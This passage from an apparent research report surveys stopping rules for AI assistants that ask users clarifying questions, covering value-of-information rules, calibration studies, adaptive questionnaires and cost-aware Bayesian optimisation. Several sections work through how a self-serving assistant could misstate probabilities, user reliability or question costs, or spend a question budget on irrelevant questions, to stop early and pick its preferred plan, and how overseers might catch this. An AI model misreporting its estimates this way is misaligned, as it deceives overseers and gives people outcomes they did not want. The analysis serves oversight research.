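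The method also allows for users who correct mistakes. If a user can reply "no, I meant the other one", the assistant can also get information by acting. Suppose that having to fix a wrong plan reduces the value of the outcome by 0.1, a question reduces it by 0.05, and the person always notices a mistake. Acting immediately is worth 0.95 and asking once first is worth 0.93, so the assistant should act. But if the person notices only half of the mistakes, acting is worth 0.725 and asking is worth 0.84, so it should ask. The decision depends on how often the assistant expects the person to catch its errors.

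Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions and on simulated household tasks, such as making breakfast for someone with unstated preferences. In the household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. On the factual questions, when the assistant's answer was final, a version that used information gain was about as accurate as REVOIR, and in some cases slightly more accurate. But with GPT-5.4-mini it asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions, as did a rule that stopped at an entropy threshold.

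When users could correct the answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed less clarification in total, counting corrections. In the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, every other method asked more questions. Giving ordinary reasoning models more time to think didn't make them ask more. Above a low setting, they asked for very little clarification, and the researchers suggest that they spent the extra effort on composing an answer.

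Language models played the users in all of these tests. The researchers compared the simulated users' judgements of whether an answer was acceptable with human judgements, and the two agreed in 72 of 89 cases. REVOIR is a one-step rule, which its designers list as a limitation.

### The person's attention and the timing of the question

Both methods assume the assistant can know in advance how much of a burden a question will be. That is difficult when one person oversees several agents, because a question from one agent delays the answers to the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can search existing records for a missing fact, ask the person, or work on other parts of the task.

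An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a search of the records has an even chance of success and the person is available half the time. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, and the person answers in half of the cases. An agent with one more piece of independent work should ask immediately and do that work while it waits, and the person answers in three-quarters of the cases. Because asking more often is the better policy here, Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent uses human attention.

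They also prove that no score computed for each task separately can always put the questions in the best order. In their example, task A is urgent but its missing fact is probably in the records, while task B's probably isn't. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. Adding a task C that only the person can resolve reverses the order: the person should answer B while A's agent searches, since A may not need the person at all. Adding C therefore changes the true cost of A's question though A itself hasn't changed, and an agent that sees only its own task can't calculate that cost.

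Timing also matters within a single task. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, 2026) removed information from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it at set points while the agents worked. On a benchmark of short tool-use tasks, agents told the goal after 10 percent of the work had a success rate of 0.78, counting a task as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The rate fell to 0.50 when they were told at 30 percent and 0.39 at 70 percent, about the same as when they were never told (0.40). Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly. The success rate was 0.46 when agents received it at 10 percent and 0.36 at 50 percent, compared with 0.33 when they never received it.

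The results don't support the abstract's general claim that waiting past the middle of a task to ask is worse than never asking. On software repair tasks, information about the goal, the data or the constraints still helped when it arrived after 90 percent of the work was done. On a third benchmark, which simulates office work, the timing of goal information made no reliable difference.

Gulati and colleagues also let three models from 2025 decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 percent of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The first question came on average 43 to 50 percent of the way through, too late to help much if the goal was unclear. Claude asked less often than GPT-5.2 but succeeded in more sessions, 11 percent compared with 3 percent, though other differences between the models could explain that.

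### Who supplies the numbers

An assistant following these rules can produce almost any decision by changing its estimates. The table uses the earlier example of two plans at even odds, with answers that are right 80 percent of the time and a true cost of 0.05. Each figure in the last column is a false estimate that would be enough by itself to stop the assistant from asking the first question, which is really worth 0.3.

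| Input | Source in Dong and colleagues | Source in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | False figure that prevents the first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each intent | The model | The model | 0.76 for the quick plan instead of 0.50 |
| Reliability of answers | The model's predicted answers | The model's predicted answers | 54% instead of 80% |
| Worth of each outcome | Fixed points in the guessing games | The model | 0.85 for the wrong plan instead of 0 |
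| Cost of a question | The researchers | Limits set in advance, partly applied to replies the model predicts | 0.31 instead of 0.05 |

The first false figure is the most useful to an assistant that prefers the quick plan, because it stops the questions and also appears to justify choosing that plan. The third looks considerate because it implies that the person would be nearly as happy with either plan. An assistant that expects corrections can also overstate how reliably the person would notice a mistake.

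The researchers controlled the cost in both sets of experiments, and Dong and colleagues also fixed the rewards in their guessing games. A deployed assistant would need someone to supply these figures for each request. If the assistant also estimates them, it supplies every term in the comparison meant to justify its own decision. After the first answer, though, it can stop without using false figures, because the next question already has a value of zero under the one-step rule.

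### How accurate the estimates are

A model's probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 80 percent of the predictions it makes with 80 percent confidence are right. Dong and colleagues found reasonable calibration for animals and worse calibration for diseases. They checked only the model's top guess in each case, although the rule uses the whole distribution.

Most of the recent measurements show overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average stated confidence of 88 percent but an accuracy of 79 percent, and confidence fell too little as the tasks became harder. An error that large can change a stopping decision. Suppose that before the first question, the evidence supports a probability of 0.70 for the quick plan, but the assistant states 0.79. The calculated value of asking then falls from 0.10 to 0.01. If the user's effort is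 valued at 0.05, the assistant acts when it should have asked.

Agents that seek clarification have the same problem. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of getting such agents to state their confidence, and in all three the stated confidence consistently exceeded the agents' success rate. The figures were still useful for ranking cases from less to more certain. But a ranking doesn't help much with a value-of-information rule, which multiplies probabilities by utilities and so needs accurate probabilities.

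Predicting what a particular person likes may be even harder. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026), two models predicted which comments users of a Luxembourgish website would like. Both were overconfident, and a simple statistical baseline was more accurate and better calibrated. Fine-tuning on the task reduced the error substantially.

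Conversation can introduce further errors in an assistant's confidence. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) finds that persuasion and other user feedback can make calibration worse over several turns. In the dialogues studied in *Not One Belief* (2026), stated confidence changed mainly with the number of turns rather than the evidence, though mostly in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. If an assistant's confidence rises just because the conversation has gone on longer, it will eventually stop asking questions regardless of what the user has said.

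Asking the model for a full set of probabilities, as Dong and colleagues do, is only a partial remedy. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which this method improved calibration on several sets of questions with fixed answers but worsened it for a small model on olympiad mathematics. Even well-calibrated estimates may not be useful. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a model that always states its average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't distinguish its good predictions from its bad ones.

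### How training affects asking

Developers commonly train assistants on human judgements of which response is better, and some evidence suggests that this makes them ask fewer questions. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) measured how often models used grounding acts, which establish shared understanding in a conversation and include follow-up questions and acknowledgements. After one common form of this training, the rate fell by an average of 7.0 percent. Longer training with another method also made the models' use of these acts less humanlike. Ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations had no clear effect. Those models are now several generations old, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

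According to *STaR-GATE* (2024), training usually rewards a single response, so a model gets credit for an answer that looks good immediately and none for a question that would have led to a better answer later. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) instead has annotators judge the final answer after the user has replied. When asking and answering directly do equally well, the method favours the direct answer, which works like a small penalty on each question.

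Later experiments confirm that rewards can push models towards asking questions. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), reinforcement learning that encouraged clarifying questions raised a model's score on writing tasks from 0.50 to 0.65, while fine-tuning on example conversations lowered it to 0.46. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards models for asking the right question at the right time, and reports more successful tasks and shorter dialogues. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), a trained assistant tested with human participants came closer to the intended target and used 1,420 fewer tokens per round, mostly by cutting its internal reasoning. None of these studies isolates the effect of training a model to finish quickly, so they don't show whether rewarding speed would make it ask fewer questions.

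The experiments on calibration and training found errors and habits, but none shows a language model misreporting its estimates in order to stop asking, and none was designed to detect this. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* comes closest. It suggests that an agent already committed to an action has an incentive to justify it, but this is an interpretation of the overconfidence that the experiment did not test. In a single conversation, overconfidence would look the same whether it came from poor calibration or from a preference for the quick plan. To separate the two, an experiment would have to give the model a reason to prefer one plan, then reverse that reason while keeping the user's answers the same, and check whether the reported probabilities changed with it.

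## Questionnaires that stop at a confidence level or a question limit

An agent that weighs each question against the user's effort has to estimate how much every outcome is worth and how much effort each question takes. Stopping at a confidence level or a question limit requires neither estimate, and many questionnaires and exams use both rules. According to NCLEX's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)*, the US licensing exam for nurses ends when the computer is 95 percent certain that a candidate is above or below the passing standard, or when the exam reaches its maximum length. An agent using these rules has fewer inputs to misstate, but it can still reach the confidence level by overstating how reliable the person's answers are, or use up its limit on questions that don't matter.

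### How the posterior works

In *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek study how to find a user's best alternative by asking them to compare alternatives in pairs. The user answers each question with a ratio, such as liking water twice as much as coffee. Comparing every pair among 15 alternatives would take 105 questions. Their system, ALEC, starts with a few comparisons that link all the alternatives, then adds one question at a time and re-ranks after each answer. It normally asks the user to compare the current leader with the highest-ranked alternative they haven't yet compared with it.

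The choice model works with the logarithms of the ratios:

log a_ij = u_i − u_j + error

Here a_ij is the person's answer and u_i is the logarithm of how much they value alternative i. The errors are independent and have the same standard deviation, σ, for every pair. A σ of 0.3 means that an answer is typically off by a factor of about 1.35. The system starts with no opinion about the values and with a rough prior for σ, whose scale, σ₀, the designer chooses. After each answer it finds the values that best fit all the answers, and calculates a bound on the probability that the leader, ℓ, is not the best alternative:

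β = Σ F( −(x_ℓ − x_j) / (s√R_ℓj) )

The sum runs over the leader's rivals. For each rival j, x_ℓ − x_j is the estimated gap, and s is an estimate of σ that combines the prior scale with any inconsistencies in the answers. R measures how indirect the evidence is. If a chain of three comparisons links two alternatives, R is 3, and asking about the pair directly would reduce it to 0.75. F, the distribution function of Student's t, converts these figures into the probability that the rival is really better. Adding these probabilities counts some cases more than once, so β is conservative.

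The paper's worked example has seven drinks and six starting comparisons. Water ranks first, and the person likes it twice as much as coffee or soda. With σ₀ at 0.3, the probability that coffee is really better than water is 0.07, and the corresponding probabilities for all six other drinks sum to 0.353.

### Five stopping rules

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek consider five stopping rules. The fixed-budget rule stops after a set number of extra comparisons. The leader-complete rule stops once the person has compared the leader directly with every other alternative. The posterior rule stops when β falls to a chosen level, here 0.10, and the capped version adds a limit of 2n extra comparisons, where n is the number of alternatives. The tolerance rule stops when there is at most a 0.10 probability that the leader is more than 5 percent worse than the best alternative.

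The table shows how many extra questions each rule takes in the drinks example. The paper gives the results for the leader-complete rule and for the posterior rule at a prior scale of 0.3. The other results were calculated for this report from the same answers.

| Stopping rule | Extra questions, σ₀ = 0.3 | Extra questions, σ₀ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | Set in advance | Set in advance |
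| Leader compared with all others | 4 | 4 |
| Posterior rule | 2 | 5 |
| Posterior rule capped at 14 | 2 | 5 |
| Tolerance rule (5 percent) | 2 | 4 |

Water leads from the start, so every rule recommends it. The number of questions depends more on the designer's assumption about the person's errors than on the choice between the posterior and tolerance rules.

The leader-complete rule doesn't depend on that assumption, but its result can be wrong because people's answers aren't always consistent. An alternative can win all its direct comparisons and still lose once the system takes every pair into account. In the simulations, an alternative that won all its direct comparisons also won on the full set of pairs in 83 to 96 percent of runs. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek derive a condition that guarantees agreement, but it is so strict that it covered at most 0.2 percent of these winners when there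 were 11 or more alternatives.

The simulations used 1,000 artificial people at each noise level. The next table shows the results for 15 alternatives. Its last three columns are for the protocol the researchers recommend, which combines the tolerance rule with a cap of 30 extra questions and sets σ₀ at 0.6.

| True σ | Best found, budget of 15 | Best found, budget of 30 | Average questions under protocol | Runs that met the tolerance rule | Loss above 5 percent in those runs |
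|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 82.1% | 85.9% | 20.2 | 70% | 0.1% |
| 0.30 | 68.2% | 75.2% | 23.7 | 49% | 3.5% |
| 0.50 | 56.0% | 65.2% | 26.6 | 28% | 9.5% |

Asking about all 105 pairs would have found the best alternative in 85.5, 76.1 and 67.5 percent of runs, so a limit of 30 extra questions loses little accuracy. The protocol skips some of those 30 questions, mostly when the answers are consistent. No people took part, so the study doesn't show whether people find the shorter questionnaire less tiring or answer as consistently as the model assumes.

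### Why the system reports its reason for stopping

ALEC reports the leader, the final value of β (or the equivalent bound for the tolerance rule) and whether it stopped because it met its criterion, reached its question limit or had no pairs left to ask about. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek include the reason for stopping because a run that reaches the limit has not met the criterion. At the highest noise level, 72 percent of the runs with 15 alternatives reached the limit. Without the reason, a person could easily assume that a recommendation from one of those runs was as well supported as the others.

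In the NCLEX nursing exam, the rule for passing also depends on why the exam stopped. If the exam reaches its maximum length, the 95 percent certainty requirement no longer applies, and the candidate passes if the final estimate of their ability is at or above the standard.

A stated reason for stopping helps an overseer only if the inputs are sound. "Criterion met" can be accurate even if the calculation started from a false σ₀, and "budget exhausted" doesn't show whether the questions were useful. The overseer also needs the questions, the answers and the assumed error rate, so that someone else can repeat the calculation.

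### What comparisons of stopping rules have found

Machine-learning researchers face a similar problem when they pay people to label examples for a classifier, and they usually avoid it by fixing the budget. A literature review in *The Speed-up Factor* (2026) counted 169 papers that compared methods at a set budget and 26 at a set level of performance.

Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues (2021), in *Hitting the Target*, made the first large comparison of stopping criteria for this kind of labelling. They tested 13 criteria on nine datasets and gave each a total cost:

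C = (1 − a)mn + jl

The first term is the cost of the classifier's mistakes, where a is its accuracy, m the cost of a mistake and n the number of predictions it will make. The second is the cost of labelling, with j labels at l each. In one example, a classifier classifies 336,000 mammograms, a mistake costs $10,742 on average and a label costs $13.60. One percentage point of accuracy is worth about $36 million, or more than 2.6 million labels, so the best criteria stopped late. In the other example, an advertiser makes 2,000 predictions at $20 per mistake and $1 per label. A percentage point is worth only 400 labels, and the best criteria stopped when the classifier's predictions were barely changing or not changing at all.

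Across all the datasets, a criterion of that kind called "stabilizing predictions" was the cheapest with the main type of classifier when the two costs were roughly balanced. When labels were expensive, criteria that stopped while accuracy was still rising quickly did best. Seven of the 13 criteria sometimes failed to stop. One cutoff on the classifier's uncertainty stopped on only one of the nine datasets. Another was among the cheapest when labels were cheap, but it never stopped on one dataset and failed to stop more than half the time on a second. Designers add a question limit to a cutoff to guard against such failures.

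Health questionnaires have the same problem. *Reducing patient burden of PROMs in healthcare through advanced computerized adaptive testing* describes tests that have at least four questions and stop when the standard error falls below 0.32 or after 12 questions. The anxiety test took 9.98 questions on average, and the average standard error at the end was 0.36, so some respondents must have reached the limit without meeting the cutoff. The average fell to 5.58 questions when the test also stopped if another question improved precision too little.

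Two newer studies looked at screening abstracts for a literature review, with software putting the most promising ones first. *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 stopping methods on 81 datasets. Only one method never stopped before reaching its target, and it usually stopped well after. When the target was 80 percent of the relevant abstracts, it found 98 percent on average. One of the study's authors had helped to invent that method. *When to stop reviewing* (Kempny, Annac and colleagues, 2026) ran 35,000 simulated screenings on five datasets. The share of abstracts that a researcher had to read to find every relevant one averaged 2.9 percent in one dataset and 76.9 percent in another, so no single percentage would have worked as a reading limit for both.

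These studies concern labels and documents, where a simulation can check answers against known correct ones, so their error rates don't apply to preferences. But they show that a threshold or limit that works in one setting can fail badly in another. *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (2026) compares three stopping criteria and reaches a similar conclusion. It recommends treating stopping as a decision about costs and benefits rather than a check that the results have stabilized.

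### Overstating the person's reliability

The next table shows how much sooner an agent can pass a posterior cutoff by overstating the person's reliability. It uses the earlier example of the assistant with the careful plan and the quick plan. The assistant starts from even odds and gets answers that are actually right 80 percent of the time. The assistant stops once it reports a probability of at least 95 percent for either plan.

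| Assumed reliability | Lead needed | Reported posterior | Correct posterior | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 4.85 |
| 82% | 2 | 0.954 | 0.941 | 2.94 |
| 95% | 1 | 0.950 | 0.800 | 1 |

Overestimating the accuracy of the user's answers by two percentage points is enough to remove nearly two questions on average. If the assistant assumes 95 percent accuracy, it stops after one answer and reports a 5 percent risk of error, but it is wrong 20 percent of the time.

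In simulations of ALEC, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek set σ₀ at 0.3 when the true σ was 0.5. More than 17 percent of the runs that met the tolerance rule then had a loss above 5 percent, although the rule nominally limits that share to 10 percent. They chose the low σ₀ to test the method's sensitivity, but a self-serving agent could choose it to finish sooner. In the drinks example, a σ₀ of 0.14 lowers β to 0.09 before the first extra question, so the agent would stop at once under the posterior rule.

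ALEC has a partial defence, because inconsistent answers raise its estimate of the noise. The prior for σ has the weight of only two observations. If the true σ is 0.5, σ₀ is 0.14 and the person has answered 20 more questions than the minimum needed to link the alternatives, the estimate of σ would be about 0.48. It would be only 0.20 if the prior had the weight of 200 observations. But the defence does nothing at the start of the drinks example, because the six starting comparisons don't overlap and so can't contradict one another.

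An assistant that prefers the quick plan gains more by applying the false figure selectively. It could treat every answer for the quick plan as considered, and therefore 95 percent reliable, and every answer for the careful plan as hurried, and therefore only 80 percent reliable. A person who wants the careful plan would then get the quick one about 31 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent if the assistant used 80 percent for every answer. Some legitimate choice models also weight answers differently, for example by how long the person took, so an overseer can't treat unequal weights as proof of manipulation.

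The agent can also make the person look more reliable without misstating any numbers. In the drinks example with σ₀ at 0.3, suppose the agent asks the person to compare tea with milk and tea with wine, and both answers fit the earlier ones exactly. Neither answer helps show whether water is better than coffee or soda, its closest rivals. But consistent answers lower the estimated noise for every pair, so β falls from 0.353 to 0.052. After ALEC's own first two questions, both about water, β is 0.049. The calculation is correct if the person's errors are equally large on every pair. If the person finds it harder to choose between favourites, β is too low, and the agent has passed the cutoff by asking easy questions. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek say that their model leaves out unequal errors.

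Some rules do not estimate how reliable the answers are. *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (Shah and Yu, 2026) studies votes in which the system asks voters for their next favourite and stops only when no possible remaining answers could change the winner. Anyone with the list of answers can check that the system was right to stop. However, the system treats every answer as correct and may have to ask many people. When the option with the most first choices wins, at least half of the voters must answer before the winner is certain.

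### Spending a budget on questions that change nothing

A question limit doesn't control what the agent asks about. Suppose the assistant must ask exactly five questions. If all five are about the choice of plan, it picks the right one 94.2 percent of the time. If it asks about the colour of the calendar, the format of the summary and other details that don't affect the choice, its odds of picking the right plan are still even, as they were at the start. It has kept to the limit and can now pick the quick plan, which is wrong for half of the people it might be serving.

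An agent can also waste questions in less obvious ways. At the highest noise level with 15 alternatives, ALEC found the best one in 56.0 percent of runs after 15 extra questions, compared with 43.8 percent for a method that chose questions at random. A third method chose the questions that would most improve the estimates for all the alternatives together, and found the best one in 47.9 percent of runs. That is a reasonable goal, but many of its questions compare alternatives that have little chance of being the best. An overseer who saw only the number of questions could not tell these three methods apart.

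If the budget limits total cost instead of the number of questions, the agent can also use it up by reporting a high cost for one question. A limit on the number of questions prevents that. The agent shouldn't set either limit, since a budget of one question would have the same effect as a cutoff that is too easy to meet.

### Why false beliefs do less damage under a budget

With a mandatory budget, the assistant's beliefs don't affect when it stops. If it claims that answers are 95 percent reliable when the correct figure is 80 percent, it still has to ask all five questions. Starting from even odds, it picks the plan that most of the answers favour under either figure, so its accuracy stays at 94.2 percent. Under the 95 percent cutoff, the same false claim reduces accuracy from 98.5 to 80 percent.

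A false prior can still distort the final choice. Suppose the assistant starts by claiming to be 99 percent sure that the person wants the quick plan. If it stops at a confidence level, it asks nothing, and everyone who wants the careful plan gets the quick one. If it stops at the five-question limit, it switches to the careful plan only when all five answers favour it, so people who want that plan still get the quick one 67 percent of the time.

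With a question budget, an overseer who starts from even odds can use the five answers to choose the right plan 94.2 percent of the time, whatever the assistant claimed to believe. If the assistant instead stops too early at a confidence cutoff, the overseer can correct the false prior but has no answers to update it with. This protection depends on the answers being relevant, so a budget works best when the overseer also controls or checks which questions the assistant asks.

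## A stopping rule with a proven guarantee: Bayesian optimisation with costly evaluations

A question budget limits the damage from an agent's false beliefs, but it doesn't depend on whether the next question is worth asking. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stopping rule that takes this into account, and proves that on average the rule leaves the user no worse off, after costs, than stopping after the first evaluation. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best of many options when each one takes a lot of time or money to try, such as the settings for a machine-learning model that takes hours to train. Trying an option could also mean asking a person to rate it. The guarantee then limits how much of the person's time an agent can waste. It can't be used to detect an agent that stops too early, because an agent that stops after one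 rating meets the guarantee exactly.

### Pandora's box

The rule comes from a search problem that Weitzman called Pandora's problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). A searcher faces several closed boxes, each with an unknown reward inside. She knows the cost of opening each box and the probabilities of the rewards it might hold, and the contents of one box reveal nothing about the others. She can open as many boxes as she likes, in any order, but she can keep only one reward from the boxes she has opened.

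Weitzman gives each box a reservation value, z. If the searcher already had a reward of z in hand, she would be indifferent between opening the box and leaving it closed:

E[ max(v − z, 0) ] = c

Here v is the reward in the box and c is the cost of opening it. The left side is the expected improvement over z. If a box is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability, opening it improves on z by 1 − z half the time, so ½(1 − z) = c and z = 1 − 2c (for costs up to 0.5). At a cost of 0.1, the reservation value is 0.8.

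Weitzman proves that the best policy is to open the box with the highest reservation value, and to stop once the best reward found exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. This can mean starting with a box that has a lower expected reward after costs. In a version of his example in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023), box A costs 15 to open and holds 55 or 100 with equal chance, while box B costs 20 and holds 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The searcher should start with B because its reservation value is 140 and A's is 70, even though the expected reward after costs is 62.5 for A and only 28 for B. Starting with B earns her 78 on average, compared with 75 for the best plan that starts with A. If she opens A first, she will want to open B whatever she finds, but if she opens B first and finds 240, she can skip A.

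A one-step rule stops too early in the example of the careful and the quick plan, but in Pandora's problem it stops at the right time. Opening a box reveals its exact value, so a box that isn't worth opening on its own doesn't become worth opening because another could be opened after it. The one-step rule can still open the boxes in the wrong order. In an example from Scully and Terenin, the searcher has 10 in hand and two boxes left, which cost 1 each to open. One holds 14 with probability 0.5 and the other holds 18 with probability 0.2. The one-step rule opens the 14 box first because its expected immediate gain is larger, and earns 11.3 on average. The reservation values are 12 for the 14 box and 13 for the 18 box, so the best policy opens the 18 box first and earns 11.4 on average.

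### Two forms of the same stopping rule

In Bayesian optimisation the options usually resemble one another, so a result for one changes the estimates for others. The standard model is a Gaussian process, which gives every untried option an estimated value and a measure of uncertainty, and updates both after each result. Xie and colleagues judge a method by its cost-adjusted regret:

R = E[ max f(x) − y* + Σ c(x_t) ]

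f(x) is the value of option x, y* is the best value found by the time the agent stops, and the sum is the cost of all the evaluations. Regret is therefore what the user loses by not having the best option, plus what the search cost. (Xie and colleagues minimise an error rate. The formulas here are turned round so that higher values are better.)

The index of an untried option, g(x), is its reservation value, calculated from the current posterior:

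E[ max(f(x) − g(x), 0) | results so far ] = c(x)

The agent stops when g(x) ≤ y* for every untried option. Equivalently, it stops when no option's expected improvement is worth its cost:

E[ max(f(x) − y*, 0) | results so far ] ≤ c(x) for every untried x

The two conditions agree because expected improvement falls as the value in hand, y*, rises. The index g(x) is defined as the value of y* at which expected improvement equals the cost, so expected improvement exceeds the cost exactly when y* is below g(x). For example, suppose the agent has 0.6 in hand and can evaluate an option worth 1 or 0 at a cost of 0.1. The index is 0.8, which is more than 0.6, and the expected improvement is 0.2, which is more than 0.1, so the agent continues under both conditions.

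The agent can choose its next option by the highest index or by the highest ratio of expected improvement to cost. These methods may try different options, but they stop under the same condition. Xie and colleagues convert costs to the same unit as values by multiplying them by an exchange rate, λ. Someone willing to spend 1,000 seconds to gain 0.01 in accuracy has a λ of 0.00001. Xie and colleagues stress that whoever sets the problem also fixes λ, and that the user shouldn't tune it.

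### How well the rule performed

Xie and colleagues compared their rule with six others. Two were simple heuristics: one stops when the best result hasn't changed for five evaluations, and the other when recent improvement is small relative to the spread of results. The other four used estimates of remaining regret or expected improvement, with thresholds that ignore the cost of an evaluation. Each test had 50 runs. On simulated functions with eight dimensions, where the Gaussian process was the right model, the new rule came close to the best stopping time in hindsight.

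The results were more mixed on real machine-learning tasks. The table shows how often the rule ranked first, or in the top three of the seven, across 35 datasets for tuning neural networks. The last row shows what random ranking would produce.

| Exchange rate λ | First, choosing by index | Top three, choosing by index | First, choosing by ratio | Top three, choosing by ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
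| 0.001 | 9 | 21 | 13 | 24 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 21 | 14 | 26 |
| 0.00001 | 7 | 26 | 13 | 28 |
| Random ranking | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |

The rule is clearly better than chance, but on most datasets some other rule beat it. In a separate search over network designs, both simple heuristics had lower regret than the rule on two of three image datasets.

On six datasets, the rule stopped before the cap of 200 evaluations in 584 of 600 runs, whereas a rule based on confidence bounds reached the cap in 585. This reliability depends on how the agent chooses which options to evaluate. When Xie and colleagues paired their rule with a selection method that ignores costs, it did not stop in any of 300 runs. An agent could therefore follow the stopping rule exactly and keep asking, because it never tries the options whose results would end the search.

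Because early estimates fluctuate, the researchers also had to keep the rules from stopping too soon. They allowed no rule to stop during the first 20 evaluations, and in the harder simulations they averaged the stopping signal over 20 evaluations. In one run, averaging delayed the stop from 24 evaluations to 119 and reduced the regret from 4.04 to 2.78. A 20-evaluation minimum may be reasonable for training runs, but many people would lose patience if a preference-learning agent had to ask them at least 20 questions.

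### Asking a person to rate options

Suppose an assistant is choosing a holiday flat and can ask the person to rate flats from 0 to 1. Much of the Bayesian optimisation set-up applies. Some flats take longer to judge than others, so costs vary. The person can usually go back to a flat they rated earlier. A high rating for one flat by the sea raises the estimates for similar flats, as in a Gaussian process.

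But Xie and colleagues assume that an evaluation reveals an option's value almost exactly, and they leave noisy evaluations to future work. People's ratings vary with mood and attention, and the highest rating is likely to be too high. If three flats are each worth 0.5, and each rating is 0.2 too high or too low with equal chance, the best of the three ratings averages 0.65. An assistant that treats that rating as the flat's true value overestimates the best option it has found and stops too soon. Noise also brings back the one-step rule's tendency to stop early.

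Many systems ask for comparisons because, as *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) notes, people find absolute scores hard to give. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual choice model for this setting:

P(1 preferred to 2) = Φ( (f(x₁) − f(x₂)) / (√2 σ) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the size of the noise. If two flats differ in value by σ, the person picks the better one 76 percent of the time. With only comparisons, the assistant never observes y*, so it has to estimate it for the stopping condition. Comparisons also measure value only relative to the noise, so they don't show how much a better flat is worth in minutes of the person's time. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) proves that an assistant can find a nearly optimal option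 with about as many comparisons as it would need ratings, but it doesn't give a rule for when to stop.

Weitzman's searcher can't take a box without opening it, but an assistant can book a flat the person never rated. If the only flat available is worth 1 or 0 with equal chance, and asking for a rating subtracts 0.1, an assistant following Weitzman's rule asks and ends with 0.4 on average, while booking without asking gives 0.5. *Whether or Not to Open Pandora's Box* (Doval, 2018) shows that ranking boxes by an index is no longer optimal once the searcher can take a closed box. Beyhaghi and Cai report that finding the best policy is then computationally intractable in general, although simpler plans can achieve 80 percent of the best value.

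Unrated options matter most when one answer reveals the value of several. Suppose the best rating so far is 0.6 and two flats remain. One is worth 1 and the other 0, but the assistant doesn't know which is which, and a question costs 0.25. Each flat has an expected improvement of 0.2, which is less than the cost of a question, so an assistant following the rule stops. But rating either flat would reveal the value of both, and the assistant could then book the better one for a net result of 0.75. Following the rule honestly therefore leaves the person 0.15 worse off. *The Staged Pandora's Box* (Vu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proves that when results for one candidate inform about others, no rule that assesses each candidate separately is best in every case.

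A rating can also be a poor guide to how the person will feel later. The network-tuning experiments had a similar problem, because the agent received errors from one set of data and the researchers scored it on another. On the 21 datasets where the rule (choosing by index, at a λ of 0.0001) ranked in the top three, the 20 best settings on the two sets of data overlapped by 84 percent on average, compared with 36 percent on the other 14 datasets. Xie and colleagues don't claim that the mismatch caused the weaker results, but no stopping rule can correct for ratings that predict satisfaction badly.

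### What the guarantee rules out

The theorem of Xie and colleagues bounds the cost-adjusted regret:

R ≤ U + C

U is the expected gap between the first option and the best one, and C is the cost of the first evaluation. Their sum is the regret of an agent that stops right after the first evaluation. To prove the bound, the researchers show that every option the agent tries before stopping has an expected improvement at least as large as its cost. The total expected improvement is therefore at least the total expected cost of the evaluations after the first, so on average the agent does no worse by continuing than by stopping after the first evaluation.

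The theorem also limits the expected total cost to U + C. If the first flat is expected to fall 0.4 short of the best and each question costs 0.05, the total can't exceed 0.45 on average, or nine questions. An agent that prolongs the questioning by understating its cost can break these limits. Suppose the best option found so far is worth 0.6, the next is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, and the true cost of a question is 0.3. An agent that claims the cost is 0.1 asks the question, and the person ends up with 0.5 on average instead of 0.6. Over enough cases, an overseer who knew the true costs could see that the extra questions left the person worse off.

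Stopping too early leaves no such evidence. Suppose the first flat is rated 0.6 and ten others remain, each independently worth 1 or 0 with equal chance, at a cost of 0.01 per question. An agent that follows the rule asks until it finds a flat worth 1, which takes about two questions and leaves the person with about 0.98 after costs. Stopping immediately leaves them with 0.60. Both agents meet the guarantee. In one of Xie and colleagues' simulations with low evaluation costs, immediate stopping had a regret of 0.69, so far above the other methods that they left it off the chart.

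They also prove that the bound can't be improved in the worst case. If every evaluation costs at least as much as the difference between the best and worst possible values, stopping immediately is optimal. An agent that rates flats from 0 to 1 could exploit this by claiming that each question costs 1. Its immediate stop would then look optimal as well as permissible.

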